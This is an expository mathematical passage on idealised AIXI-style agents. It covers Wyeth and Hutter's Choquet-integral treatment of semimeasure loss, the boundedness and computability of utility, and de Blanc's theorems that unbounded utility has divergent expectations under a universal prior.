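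Wyeth and Hutter doubt this interpretation and treat the loss as ignorance instead, since a program that produces no further output may only have stopped predicting. A program can also model the destruction of the agent's hardware without any semimeasure loss, by sending blank percepts forever. On this view, the mixture is an effective way to pool predictions, and one can use it without claiming that one of the programs is literally true.

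Only infinite histories then need utilities, but the agent no longer has a single probability distribution over them. It has a credal set, which is the term for a set of distributions in imprecise probability, a theory of beliefs too incomplete to fix exact probabilities. The credal set here is called the core of ν. It contains every probability measure p on infinite histories that satisfies

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A

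Here ν(A) is the probability under P that the history is infinite and in A, plus the probability that it stops at a finite history whose infinite continuations are all in A.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a semimeasure on binary sequences that stops before the first bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces fair coin tosses forever. It assigns probability 1/4 to a first bit of 0 and 1/4 to a first bit of 1, but 1 to the event that the first bit is either 0 or 1. The 1/2 probability of stopping is included in the last probability but not in either of the first two. A compatible measure can assign any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 to a first bit of 0.

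### The Choquet integral

An agent with a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into one number. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility function that is never negative, it is

∮ u dν = ∫_0^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

The formula integrates the probability that utility is at least b over all levels b ≥ 0. With an ordinary probability measure, this gives the ordinary expectation. If u can be negative, the integral has a second part, ∫_{−∞}^0 (ν(u ≥ b) − 1) db, which lowers the total to account for negative utility.

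Suppose the next percept determines the agent's utility, and there are two possible percepts. One has probability 0.3 and gives utility 10, the other has probability 0.2 and gives utility 4, and the remaining probability of 0.5 is unassigned. Since utility is at least 4 whichever percept comes, ν(u ≥ b) is 1 for b up to 4. It is 0.3 for b above 4 and up to 10. The integral is therefore 4 · 1 + 6 · 0.3 = 5.8.

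| Treatment of the missing 0.5 | Probability of 10 | Probability of 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history ends, with utility 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Worst compatible measure | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Normalisation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Best compatible measure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.8 |

In general, the Choquet integral of u equals the lowest expectation of u under any measure in the core of ν. One half of the proof shows that no measure in the core gives an expectation below the integral. Every such measure p assigns the event u ≥ b at least the probability ν(u ≥ b) for every level b, and integrating over b gives the bound.

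For the other half, let u_low(h) be the lowest utility among the infinite continuations of a finite history h, and let u_low equal u on infinite histories. Stopping at h guarantees a utility of at least b exactly when u_low(h) ≥ b. So ν(u ≥ b) = P(u_low ≥ b), and adding up over all levels gives

∮ u dν = expectation of u_low under P

The right side is the utility the agent expects if all the probability of stopping at h moves to the worst continuation of h. The resulting measure belongs to the core, so the integral is the lowest compatible expectation. If a history has no worst continuation, expectations under compatible measures still come arbitrarily close to the integral. Wyeth and Hutter prove the last equation as a lemma and take the general result about the minimum, for bounded utilities, from earlier work by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. An agent that maximises the integral follows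 a max-min rule, picking the policy whose worst compatible expectation is highest.

### When the integral is finite

If u always lies between −B and B, so does the Choquet integral. If u is non-negative but has no upper limit, the integral is well defined but may be infinite. For the button that yields 2^k with probability 2^-k, no probability is missing, so the core contains a single measure. That measure's expectation is infinite, so the worst-case expectation is too.

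Worst-case expectations handle utility functions with no lower bound less well than ordinary expectations do. Suppose u is bounded above but can fall arbitrarily low after any finite history. If the interaction stops at some history h with positive probability, the worst case assigns that probability to arbitrarily bad continuations of h, and the integral is minus infinity. Under the universal mixture, this probability is never exactly 0, so every policy would have a value of minus infinity and the agent could not choose between them.

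### Why the recursive value is a special case

Suppose all rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. After a history with t rewards, the worst continuation gives 0 at every later step. The lowest possible utility is then

γ_1 r_1 + γ_2 r_2 + … + γ_t r_t

which is also the score of the history if it ends there. The two interpretations give every finite history the same score, so the Choquet integral equals the recursive value. Someone who rejects the death interpretation can therefore keep using the recursive value, and read it as a worst case.

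### The two actions when 0 is not a possible reward

The rewards in the action-1-or-2 environment are 1 and 2, so the theorem does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter remark that the Choquet integral for always taking action 2 is then higher than the recursive value of 2/3, and the exact figure is easy to derive. The agent receives the reward of 2 at step t with probability 2^-t. The other 1 − 2^-t of the probability has gone missing by then, and the worst reward it can bring is 1. The worst-case expected reward at step t is

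2 · 2^-t + 1 · (1 − 2^-t) = 1 + 2^-t

and with discount weights of 2^-t the total is

Σ_t 2^-t · (1 + 2^-t) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3

Always taking action 1 loses no probability and is still worth 1, so the ranking changes. No other policy does better than always taking action 2, because the j-th use of action 2 adds 2^-j times the discount weight of its step, and that weight is largest if the agent takes action 2 at every step.

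If the lowest possible reward is r_min, the same calculation gives 2/3 + (2/3) · r_min for always taking action 2:

| Lowest possible reward | Always 1 | Always 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

The agent's choice therefore depends on which rewards its input channel allows. Adding 0 to the possible rewards makes the agent choose action 1 again, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. The worst-case calculation also leaves out the environment's rule that the reward equals the number of the action. If compatible measures had to respect that rule and the agent's policy, then always taking action 2 would have only one possible continuation, with a reward of 2 at every step. The policy's value would be 2, as it is after normalisation.

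In return, the position of zero on the reward scale no longer affects the agent's preferences. If a designer subtracts 3 from every reward, the lowest reward also falls by 3. The two values become −2 and −5/3, so the agent still prefers action 2, whereas the same shift reversed its preference under the recursive value. Negative rewards also give the agent no reason to stop its percepts, because an action that is certain to stop them leads, in the worst case, to the lowest reward forever, and no alternative can be worse.

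### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The core contains the best compatible measure as well as the worst, and the semimeasure gives no reason to prefer either. In the example with utilities of 10 and 4, the agent knows only that its expected utility is between 5.8 and 8.8. Wyeth is a little more favourable to pessimism in the note, presenting the paper as one line of evidence that pessimism under ignorance may be natural, but adds that the implications need further study.

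One argument for some pessimism is that an agent cannot steer outcomes it cannot predict, so these will tend to be worse than the ones it has arranged. That supports expecting a mediocre continuation rather than the worst one. Another argument uses the universal prior. If a history is simple and the worst percept is easy to compute, a short program produces that history and then sends the worst percept forever, so the mixture gives the worst case substantial weight. But if the best percept is just as easy to compute, a program of about the same length produces the same history and then sends the best percept forever, so the best case gets similar weight.

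Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a philosophically justified form of normalisation might be a better answer. Normalisation has a good record in prediction. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) study sequences in which a computable pattern fixes only some of the bits. They prove that the squared errors of the normalised mixture on those bits have a finite sum, with a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors is unbounded but grows slowly. These results support using normalisation to predict the next bit, given that there is one, but they do not settle how an agent should value the possibility that no percept comes.

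### Continuity and the best policy

Wyeth and Hutter's generalised AIXI maximises expected utility under the universal mixture for any non-negative, continuous utility function. Continuity means that, for every infinite history, the utilities of all histories sharing its first n steps approach that history's utility as n grows, so the distant future matters less and less.

Discounted reward is continuous when rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum. If two histories share their first n steps, their utilities can differ by at most a constant times the sum of the remaining weights, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Utility in the undiscounted waiting problem is not continuous, because acting after a very long wait is worth almost 1 but waiting forever is worth 0.

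If finite histories have their own utilities, the continuity condition covers them too, and it rules out some natural-looking goals. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, with discount weights of 2^-t, and can end the interaction at any time for an undiscounted bonus of 1. Ending after t rewards is worth 2 − 2^-t, while never ending is worth 1. The agent always gains by postponing the end but loses the bonus if it postpones forever, so no policy is best. A bonus of 2^-t restores continuity and makes every policy worth exactly 1.

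### Why a continuous utility function is bounded

When the sets of actions and percepts are finite, every continuous utility function is bounded, even though the definition of continuity does not mention a bound. This is because the space of histories is compact, meaning any infinite collection of histories contains a sequence that settles, step by step, on some limit history.

Suppose u is continuous but has no upper limit:

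- There are finitely many possible first steps, each consisting of an action and a percept. If u had an upper limit after each of them, the largest of these limits would hold for all infinite histories. So u has no upper limit after at least one first step. Pick that step.
- The same reasoning applies to the second step, the third and so on. The chosen steps form an infinite history ω.
- ω has some definite utility, say 7. But for every n, some histories that share the first n steps with ω have utilities above 1,000, or above any other number. The utilities of its neighbours therefore do not approach 7, which contradicts continuity.

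The same argument works for a lower limit. Including finite histories makes no difference, because each stage adds only one more number to those already considered.

The utility function u depends only on the history, so the same bound holds in every environment, and expected utility is finite under any mixture of environments. Wyeth and Hutter's agents can pursue many goals that no discounted sum of rewards can express, but none with unbounded utility.

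The button is an example of what continuity excludes. Suppose a machine reports a payment of 2^k through a channel that carries only 0 and 1, by sending k zeros and then a 1. Every history with a 1 in it has a finite utility. The history of endless zeros also needs a utility, but no value makes u continuous, because for every n, histories that share its first n steps and later contain a 1 have utilities of at least 2^n. If a single percept could be any whole number k, a utility of 2^k would depend only on the first percept, so it would be continuous but unbounded. The proof therefore requires finite sets of percepts.

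A bounded utility function can be discontinuous, as in the waiting problem, where utilities lie between 0 and 1. If the function is measurable, it still has a finite expectation under every policy, but there may be no policy that maximizes this expectation.

Compactness also implies that an optimal policy exists. For any ε > 0, there is an n such that any two histories that share their first n steps differ in utility by less than ε. With discounted reward, the weight remaining after step n bounded this difference. The earlier proof, which built an optimal policy step by step, still works with ε in place of that weight. Wyeth and Hutter use an argument similar to Lattimore and Hutter's for discounted reward.

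### How hard the values are to compute

A value can exist even if no program can calculate it. Leike and Hutter place different versions of AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are beyond an ordinary computer. Level 1 contains the problems a program can solve. Level 2 contains the limit computable problems, for which a program can make guesses that converge to the answer, though nobody can tell when they are close. A program could solve these problems outright if it had an oracle for which ordinary programs halt. Each higher level needs an oracle for the level below.

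| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value, infinite future | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI, recursive value | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Agent that knows the true environment, a measure | Level 2 | Level 1 |

The levels are upper limits, so some of the problems may be easier. But AIXI is never at level 1, whatever universal computer defines its prior. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then an environment could use that program to predict each action, giving a reward of 0 until the agent first deviates from the prediction and 1 forever after. This environment is in AIXI's class, with some weight w. While AIXI follows its own policy, it gets a reward of 0, and since it learns to predict the rewards of that policy, its estimate of the policy's value falls below w. The environment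 has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least w, and so is AIXI's estimate of the value of deviating. AIXI maximises estimated value, so it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

Exact optimality is harder than near-optimality because of ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimated values get closer together, but no finite number of estimates can prove that the values are equal. An agent that accepts a loss of ε only needs estimates accurate to within ε/2. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so that the agent's loss also goes to zero.

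The iterative and recursive values differ in computability because, with non-negative rewards, refining an estimate of the recursive value never lowers it. AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable, so a program can approach each of its probabilities from below, and looking one step further ahead can only add to the recursive value. Looking further ahead can lower the iterative value, however. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the interaction has an iterative value of 1 when the agent looks one step ahead, but 0 when it looks two steps ahead. For some universal computers, even a nearly optimal AIXI with an infinite future is not limit computable under the iterative value, whereas under the recursive value a nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable for every universal computer.

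When rewards can be negative, it may be impossible to compute estimates that only rise towards the recursive value. Suppose an environment sends its first percept only if a program p halts, with a reward of −1 for that percept and 0 for all later ones. With discount weights of 2^-t, the recursive value is −1/2 if p halts and 0 if it does not. Rising estimates would eventually pass −1/2 if p runs forever, but never if p halts, so a method that produced them for every p would solve the halting problem. If the first reward is +1 instead, the estimate can stay at 0 until p halts and then rise to 1/2.

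The Choquet integral avoids the difficulty even with the negative reward. If −1 is the lowest possible reward and p runs forever, the worst case is a reward of −1 at every step, for a total value of −1. If p halts, the value is −1/2. The estimate can therefore start at −1 and rise when p halts. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value of a policy is lower semicomputable whenever the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the policy and environment together form a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Requiring non-negative utility is a mild restriction, because a continuous utility function is bounded below, and adding a constant to it adds the same constant to every Choquet value.

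No such guarantee holds if a designer chooses the utilities of finite histories freely. The probability of stopping at h is ν(h) minus the probabilities of h's extensions. As a program improves its estimates, both terms rise, so their difference can rise or fall.

Wyeth and Hutter are cautious about how much this improves on earlier results. Leike and Hutter's nearly optimal agent needs only limit-computable values, so lower semicomputable values do not make it any easier to compute. Updating on a history also involves dividing by its probability, which often destroys lower semicomputability, although an agent can compare policies without dividing. Lower semicomputability does help with the time-bounded AIXItl, because it can be used to show that AIXItl converges to AIXI, depending on the strength of the proof system AIXItl uses.

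## Why unbounded utility diverges under a universal prior

An agent with unbounded utility can still have a finite expected utility if its prior gives large utilities little enough weight. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, proved in two short papers that a universal prior gives them too much.

### Short programs and enormous payments

The universal prior gives less weight to longer programs, but a short program can specify an enormous number. Suppose hypothesis t gives a reward equal to a power tower of t twos, so that hypothesis 3 gives 2^2^2 = 16. One program can generate all these hypotheses if it receives the height t as extra input. Encoding t takes 2·⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1 bits in a standard code that marks its own end, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

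| Height t | Bits for t | Weight | Payment | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/8 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/32 | 65,536 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/32 | 2^65536 | 2^65531 |

The weights in the table leave out the length of the shared program. If the program is 1,000 bits long, including it multiplies every weight by 2^-1000, and hypothesis 5 still contributes 2^64531.

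A prior that penalised length much more heavily could stop the towers from making expected utility diverge, but no computable penalty is heavy enough for all programs, because the largest number that an n-bit program can print grows faster than any computable function of n. Tibor Radó studied a version of this problem in 1962, asking how many 1s a simple machine with n internal states can write on a blank tape before it stops. For one to five states the records are 1, 4, 6, 13 and 4,098, and nobody knows the record for six. Radó proved that these records, now known as Busy Beaver numbers, eventually exceed every computable function.

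Suppose the prior gives each n-bit program a weight of at least r(n), where r is computable and positive. Then 1/r(n) is also computable, so for some n an n-bit program prints a number larger than 1/r(n). A hypothesis with this number as its utility and a weight of about r(n) contributes about 1 or more to the expected utility. Turning the program into a hypothesis adds some bits, and much of de Blanc's proof deals with these extra bits.

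### One query to an unknown function

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, reduces the environment to an unknown function h that takes a whole number and returns a whole number. The agent submits an input k, and its utility U depends only on the output h(k). It has already tested a finite set of inputs and is considering a new one. The expected utility of the new input is

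E[U(h(k))] = Σ_f p(f) · U(f(k))

where f runs over the hypotheses about h and p(f) is the probability of f. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The hypotheses include every computable function that returns an output for every input and agrees with all the tests so far.
- The prior has a computable lower bound. With the programs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, an algorithm can turn each number n into a fraction p̄(n). If program n computes one of the functions just described, then p̄(n) is greater than 0 and the probability of that function is at least p̄(n).
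- The utility function has a computable lower bound on its size. Some unbounded computable function Ū satisfies |U(n)| ≥ |Ū(n)| for every n.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility series does not converge for any untested input. Any unbounded computable utility function can serve as its own Ū, so it meets the third assumption. Bounded utility functions have finite expectations, so de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

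The prior itself need not be computable, which matters because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. The universal prior has a lower bound that can be calculated without running the programs. If the programs are numbered from 1, specifying program n takes at most 2·log₂ n + 1 bits, plus a constant c for the instruction to run it. Its complexity is therefore at most 2·log₂ n + 1 + c, so its weight is at least 2^-(c+1)/n².

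The theorem also covers priors that penalise complexity far more heavily than AIXI's does. An example in de Blanc's later paper gives program n a weight proportional to 2^-n. Ignoring constant factors, program 1,000,000 has weight 2^-1,000,000 under this prior and at least about 2^-40 under the universal prior. Expected utility would be finite under de Blanc's prior if program n always yielded utility n². The theorem still applies because no computable function of n bounds the utility from every program.

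The third assumption excludes unbounded utility functions that grow so slowly that no program can compute an unbounded lower bound for them. One example is a function that rises by 1 each time n passes another Busy Beaver number.

### The proof for a single query

For a fixed, untested input k, De Blanc defines B(x) as the largest output that any of the programs 0 to x gives on k, ignoring those that never halt. No algorithm can compute B, because it would have to determine which programs never halt on k.

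**B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.** Suppose some computable function f is at least as large as B at all but finitely many points. Adding a large enough constant to f gives a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number, so there is a program m that outputs F(m) on every input. This program is one of the programs 0 to m, so B(m) is at least F(m), which contradicts F being larger than B everywhere.

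**Every program that halts on k yields a hypothesis.** For each program n, de Blanc constructs another program, with number G(n), that works as follows:

- If the input is one the agent has already tested, return the recorded output.
- Otherwise, run program n on input k and call its output M.
- Try y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until |Ū(y)| is at least M, and return that y.

The search ends because Ū is unbounded, so if program n halts on k, program G(n) computes a function that agrees with all the agent's data and gives the new input a utility of size at least M. An algorithm can compute G(n) from n without determining whether program n halts, because it only has to insert program n into a fixed template.

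**The payments outgrow the reciprocals of the weights.** Let q(x) be the largest of the numbers 1/p̄(G(0)), 1/p̄(G(1)), …, 1/p̄(G(x)), rounded up. The function q is computable because p̄ and G are. (If p̄ is zero or negative for some program, that program computes no valid hypothesis and q can skip it.) So B(x) is larger than q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, take the program n ≤ x whose output is B(x), and let f be the function that program G(n) computes. Then

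|U(f(k))| ≥ B(x) > q(x) ≥ 1/p̄(G(n)) ≥ 1/p(f)

Multiplying by p(f) gives p(f) · |U(f(k))| > 1. Since B(x) grows without limit, this holds for infinitely many hypotheses. The terms of a convergent series must approach zero, so this series does not converge.

The recursion theorem also gives a shorter proof that does not use B. For each whole number m, there is a program that computes its own number i and then p̄(i), and on every untested input returns a y for which |Ū(y)| is at least both m and 1/p̄(i). If p̄(i) is not positive, the program uses m alone. The program always halts, so it computes a valid hypothesis, and p̄(i) must therefore be positive. Each of these hypotheses contributes at least 1, because p̄(i) is a lower bound on the program's prior weight and |Ū(y)| is at least 1/p̄(i).

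### A proposed counterexample

*A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a family of hypotheses f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on. Hypothesis f_i has probability 3/4^i and its outputs never exceed 2^i. With the unbounded utility function U(n) = n, the expected utility of any input is at most

Σ_i (3/4^i) · 2^i = 3 · Σ_i 1/2^i = 3

The arithmetic is correct, but the family omits hypotheses that the theorem requires. Commenters replied that the agent must give positive probability to every computable function that fits its data. One of them took f_4 and changed its outputs on all the untested inputs. The tests so far do not distinguish the new function from f_4, so an agent that includes one must include the other. The original poster accepted this and added a note that the counterexample fails.

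Another reply proves that no program can list the whole class. Suppose one could. Let g match the data at every tested input and, at the n-th untested input, equal the n-th listed function's output there plus 1. Then g is computable and fits the data, so it belongs to the class, but it differs from every function on the list. In the post's family, the hypothesis at position i has a payment of at most 2^i, so we can easily choose weights that fall faster than the payments rise. In the full class, payments rise with program number faster than any computable function.

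A commenter suggested keeping the full class of hypotheses and dividing each one's weight by the utility it yields. After rescaling, this can make the expectation finite, but the resulting prior has no computable lower bound. To calculate the bound for program n, an algorithm would need the utility that program n yields, and program n may never halt. Another commenter called the theorem an artifact of requiring a computable lower bound, because the bound has to exist even for programs that turn out not to compute any hypothesis.

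The criticism is correct that the proof depends on q(x) covering programs that never halt. But a prior that depends on program length meets this requirement automatically, because the length is known before the program runs. The theorem therefore applies to AIXI's prior, though not to every prior that gives positive weight to all computable hypotheses.

### Policies and infinite percept sequences

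*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem from agents that make a single query to agents like AIXI, which choose a policy and receive percepts for as long as they run.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A function from one number to another | A rule that gives each percept from all the actions so far |
| What the agent evaluates | One untested input | A policy, after any finite history |
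| What utility depends on | One output | The whole infinite sequence of percepts |
| Condition on utility | Its size is at least that of an unbounded computable function | It is computably unbounded from above or below |

The assumptions about the prior are essentially the same. The agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, and these probabilities have a computable lower bound. The proof uses deterministic environments, while AIXI's class also contains random ones. However, adding hypotheses cannot cancel an infinite expected gain and can at most add an infinite expected loss.

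The condition on utility needs more care, because a program can only read a finite part of an infinite sequence. De Blanc calls a utility function computably unbounded from above if there is a program U_L with two properties:

- When U_L halts on a finite sequence of percepts, its output is a whole number, and every infinite continuation of that sequence has at least that much utility.
- For every number m, U_L gives an output above m for some finite sequence.

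So for any level of utility, some finite sequence of percepts guarantees at least that much, whatever percepts follow, and a program can confirm the guarantee. Both properties must hold for sequences that continue the agent's actual history. A utility function is computably unbounded from below if its negative is computably unbounded from above.

For example, suppose an agent's percepts are whole numbers and its utility is its first percept. Before the first step, a first percept of n would guarantee a utility of n, however large n is, so the utility function is computably unbounded from above. Once the first percept has arrived, the utility is fixed and the condition no longer holds. If utility is instead the largest percept the agent ever receives (or 0 if there is no largest one), no finite sequence guarantees a utility above 0, because later percepts may grow without limit.

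The proof needs an algorithm that finds a sequence guaranteeing a utility of at least M. De Blanc's algorithm goes through every combination of a sequence and a number of computing steps, and runs U_L on that sequence for that many steps. The step limit keeps the search from getting stuck on a sequence where U_L runs forever. If U_L halts on some sequence with an output of at least M, the search finds that sequence in finite time.

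The remaining steps follow the earlier proof. Program n now yields an environment that runs program n on input 0 to get an output M, then searches for a percept sequence that begins with the agent's past percepts and guarantees a utility of at least M. The environment sends this sequence one percept at a time, then repeats an arbitrary percept forever. For infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1.

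The percepts in these environments don't depend on the agent's actions, so the theorem holds for every policy, including one that always does nothing.

### Plus infinity or undefined

Under the 2009 theorem, if utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. The proof shows that the average gain, E[U⁺], is infinite, but it does not bound the average loss, E[U⁻]. Expected utility is therefore plus infinity if E[U⁻] is finite and undefined if E[U⁻] is also infinite.

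By the same argument with the signs reversed, the expectation of a utility function that is computably unbounded from below is either minus infinity or undefined. If the function is computably unbounded in both directions, its expectation cannot be plus infinity or minus infinity, so it is undefined.

Consider again a machine that sends k zeros and then a 1, and give the history of endless zeros a utility of 0.

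| Utility after k zeros and a 1 | Computably unbounded | Expected utility of every policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2^k | From above | Plus infinity |
| −2^k | From below | Minus infinity |
| (−2)^k | From above and below | Undefined |

The theorem allows the expectation in the first two rows to be either infinite or undefined, and it is infinite because the utility never changes sign. The abstracts of both papers call the expected utility undefined, which is less precise than the 2009 theorem.

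An agent with any of these utility functions cannot rank its policies by expected utility, because the expectations are either all plus infinity or undefined.

Ranking two policies by the expected difference between their utilities does not solve the problem. The environments in the proof treat all policies alike, so they contribute nothing to this difference, but other environments respond to actions. Suppose one policy starts with action a and another with action b. For each environment in the proof, the class contains a version that delivers the high-utility sequence only if the first action is a, and otherwise sends the same arbitrary percept forever. It also contains a version that does the same for b. De Blanc's argument applies to both versions, so the first policy has an infinite expected advantage in the environments that reward a and an infinite expected disadvantage in those that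 reward b, which leaves the expected difference undefined.

### Why more data does not help

The 2009 theorem already holds after any finite history that leaves utility computably unbounded. Each environment in the proof exactly reproduces the percepts the agent has received, so it assigns them probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the evidence never lowers the weight of these environments and usually raises it.

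Evidence rules out many hypotheses with large rewards, but for each finite history, infinitely many others reproduce the history and give large rewards afterwards. Their programs have to contain the history, which makes them more complex than hypotheses that give large rewards from the start, but this added complexity is the same for all of them. A draft essay, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, gives the example of a program that contains all past observations and then produces something whose utility is proportional to f(m), where f is a fast-growing function and m is any whole number. Writing down the observations takes a huge number of bits C, but C does not depend on m.

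The essay estimates the weight of each such program as 2^-C/m, by counting log₂ m bits for m. This is slightly too high, because weights of 2^-C/m for all m would themselves add up to infinity. With the code used for the power towers, m takes at most 2·log₂ m + 1 bits, so the weight is at least 2^-(C+1)/m². The contributions then add up to at least

2^-(C+1) · Σ_m f(m)/m²

This sum is infinite if f(m) is at least m, because the terms are then at least 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If C is a trillion, the factor in front is extremely small, but an infinite sum multiplied by any positive number is still infinite.

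The agent can therefore be almost certain about how its environment works and still have an infinite expected utility. Suppose it has watched a machine pay 1 every day for a thousand years. For every m, it still gives some weight to the hypothesis that the machine will pay m tomorrow, and these weights fall too slowly as m grows for the expected payment to be finite. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compared such hypotheses to the idea that the laws of physics hold except on one day in October 2011. Excluding them would make the expectation finite, but the agent would have to give zero probability to hypotheses that its evidence has not ruled out.

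### Rewards of 0 and 1 without discounting

Expected utility can diverge even if each reward is small, provided the rewards can continue for long enough. Suppose the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, the agent does not discount future rewards, and environment E_n gives reward 1 at each of the first n steps and 0 forever after. The total reward in E_n is n, which is finite.

The universal prior gives E_n a weight of at least a · 2^-K(n), where the constant a is positive and accounts for the program that turns n into an environment. To see how fast these weights fall, one can use a theorem that the survey *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* presents as one of the major achievements of the field. For any lower semicomputable distribution over the whole numbers, 2^-K(n) is at least some fixed positive fraction of the probability that the distribution gives to n. Take the distribution

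1/(n(n+1)): 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …

which adds up to 1. The theorem supplies a positive number b such that 2^-K(n) is at least b/(n(n+1)). The expected total reward from these environments alone is then at least

Σ_n n · a · b/(n(n+1)) = ab · (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which is infinite.

The constants a and b may be tiny, and the sum on the right grows slowly. The actual contributions grow much faster, because some large numbers have short descriptions. For example, 2^j is about as easy to describe as j, so E_n with n = 2^j has weight at least a constant times 1/(j(j+1)).

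| j | Steps with reward 1 | 1/(j(j+1)) | Contribution, apart from the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/30 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/110 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1/420 | about 2,500 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1/1,640 | about 670 million |

If the constant is 2^-300, every contribution from j = 317 onwards is still greater than 1.

The expected reward at any one step is small, but the total over all steps is infinite. Environment E_n gives a reward at step t only if n is at least t, and the weights of those environments add up to at least ab/t. So the expected reward at step t may fall towards zero as t grows, but no faster than 1/t, up to a constant factor, and the sum of 1/t over all steps diverges.

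An environment that gives reward 1 forever has an infinite total and a positive weight, so it alone makes the agent's expected total infinite. The calculation above shows that the expected total is still infinite if all such environments are removed from the class. The same calculation applies after any history. When the reward first drops to 0, the agent can rule out every E_n except one, but the full class also contains environments that reproduce the history so far, then give reward 1 for n more steps and 0 after that.

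De Blanc's theorem does not cover this example directly, because it requires every infinite sequence of percepts to have a finite utility, and a sequence with infinitely many 1s has an infinite total. Giving such sequences a utility of 0 would make every utility finite, but the number of 1s received so far would then no longer guarantee any level of utility, so the function would not be computably unbounded. The average gain from the environments E_n would still be infinite.

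Summable discount weights or Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward would prevent this divergence.

### When the theorem applies

De Blanc's 2007 theorem requires infinitely many possible outputs. If an environment can return only finitely many different numbers, one of them has the highest utility and one the lowest, so utility is bounded.

Utility can be unbounded over infinite percept sequences even if each percept is only a 0 or a 1. For example, De Blanc's theorem applies to the machine that sends k zeros and then a 1, where the utility is 2^k, a discontinuous function of the percept sequence.

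De Blanc calls a utility function computable if programs can calculate upper and lower limits on utility from the percepts so far, and both limits converge to the true utility as more percepts arrive. Such a function is continuous, because percepts in the distant future can change the utility only slightly. If there are finitely many possible percepts, it is also bounded, so no computable utility function can meet the theorem's condition of being "computably unbounded". That condition requires only a program that sometimes confirms a lower limit on utility, and the discontinuous function 2^k meets it.

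| Possible percepts | Utility | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Any continuous function | No, the function is bounded |
| 0 and 1 | 2^k after k zeros and a 1 | Yes |
| 0 and 1 | 1 − 1/t for acting at step t, 0 for never acting | No, the function is discontinuous but bounded |
| All whole numbers | The first percept | Yes, before the first step |

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that the 2009 result assumes no time discounting, and so could count as an argument for discounting. Discounting does solve the problem in the example with rewards of 0 and 1, where the total becomes large only after a long time. But it does not help if a single reward can be any whole number, because the agent may then receive an arbitrarily large reward at the next step, and discounting all these rewards by half leaves their average infinite.

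Both theorems also assume that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc suggests that this may be his most philosophically questionable assumption, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. If utility instead depends on the state of the world, neither theorem applies, and whether the expectation is finite depends on the utility function.

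Standard AIXI meets the theorem's assumptions about the prior but not its assumption about utility. AIXI's percepts come from a finite set, and its finite lifetime or summable discount weights make the total reward continuous and bounded. The theorem also does not apply to the generalised AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter define, because its utility function is continuous and therefore bounded.

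## Restoring a finite expectation, and whether utility should be bounded

De Blanc's theorem applies to agents with an unbounded utility function and a prior over every computable environment, and an agent can avoid its conclusion by giving up one of its assumptions. De Blanc's 2009 paper ends with four ways to do this: using a bounded utility function, a smaller hypothesis class, an uncomputable utility function, or a utility function that depends on something other than percepts. A fifth way, which he does not list, is to give less weight to hypotheses in which more utility is at stake.

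| Change | Is expected utility finite? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Always | Near the bound, the agent refuses almost every gamble for more |
| Smaller hypothesis class | If the weights suit the payments | The agent rules out some computable environments in advance |
| Utility that depends on the world | For some utility functions | Limited senses no longer limit utility |
| Uncomputable utility | For some priors and utility functions | Under AIXI's prior, utility has to grow extremely slowly |
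| Prior that penalises high stakes | If the penalty is large enough | Beliefs depend on preferences |

### Smaller hypothesis classes

If only finitely many hypotheses remain and a policy has finite expected utility under each, then its expected utility under the mixture is also finite. If infinitely many remain, restricting the class can make the expectation finite but does not guarantee it.

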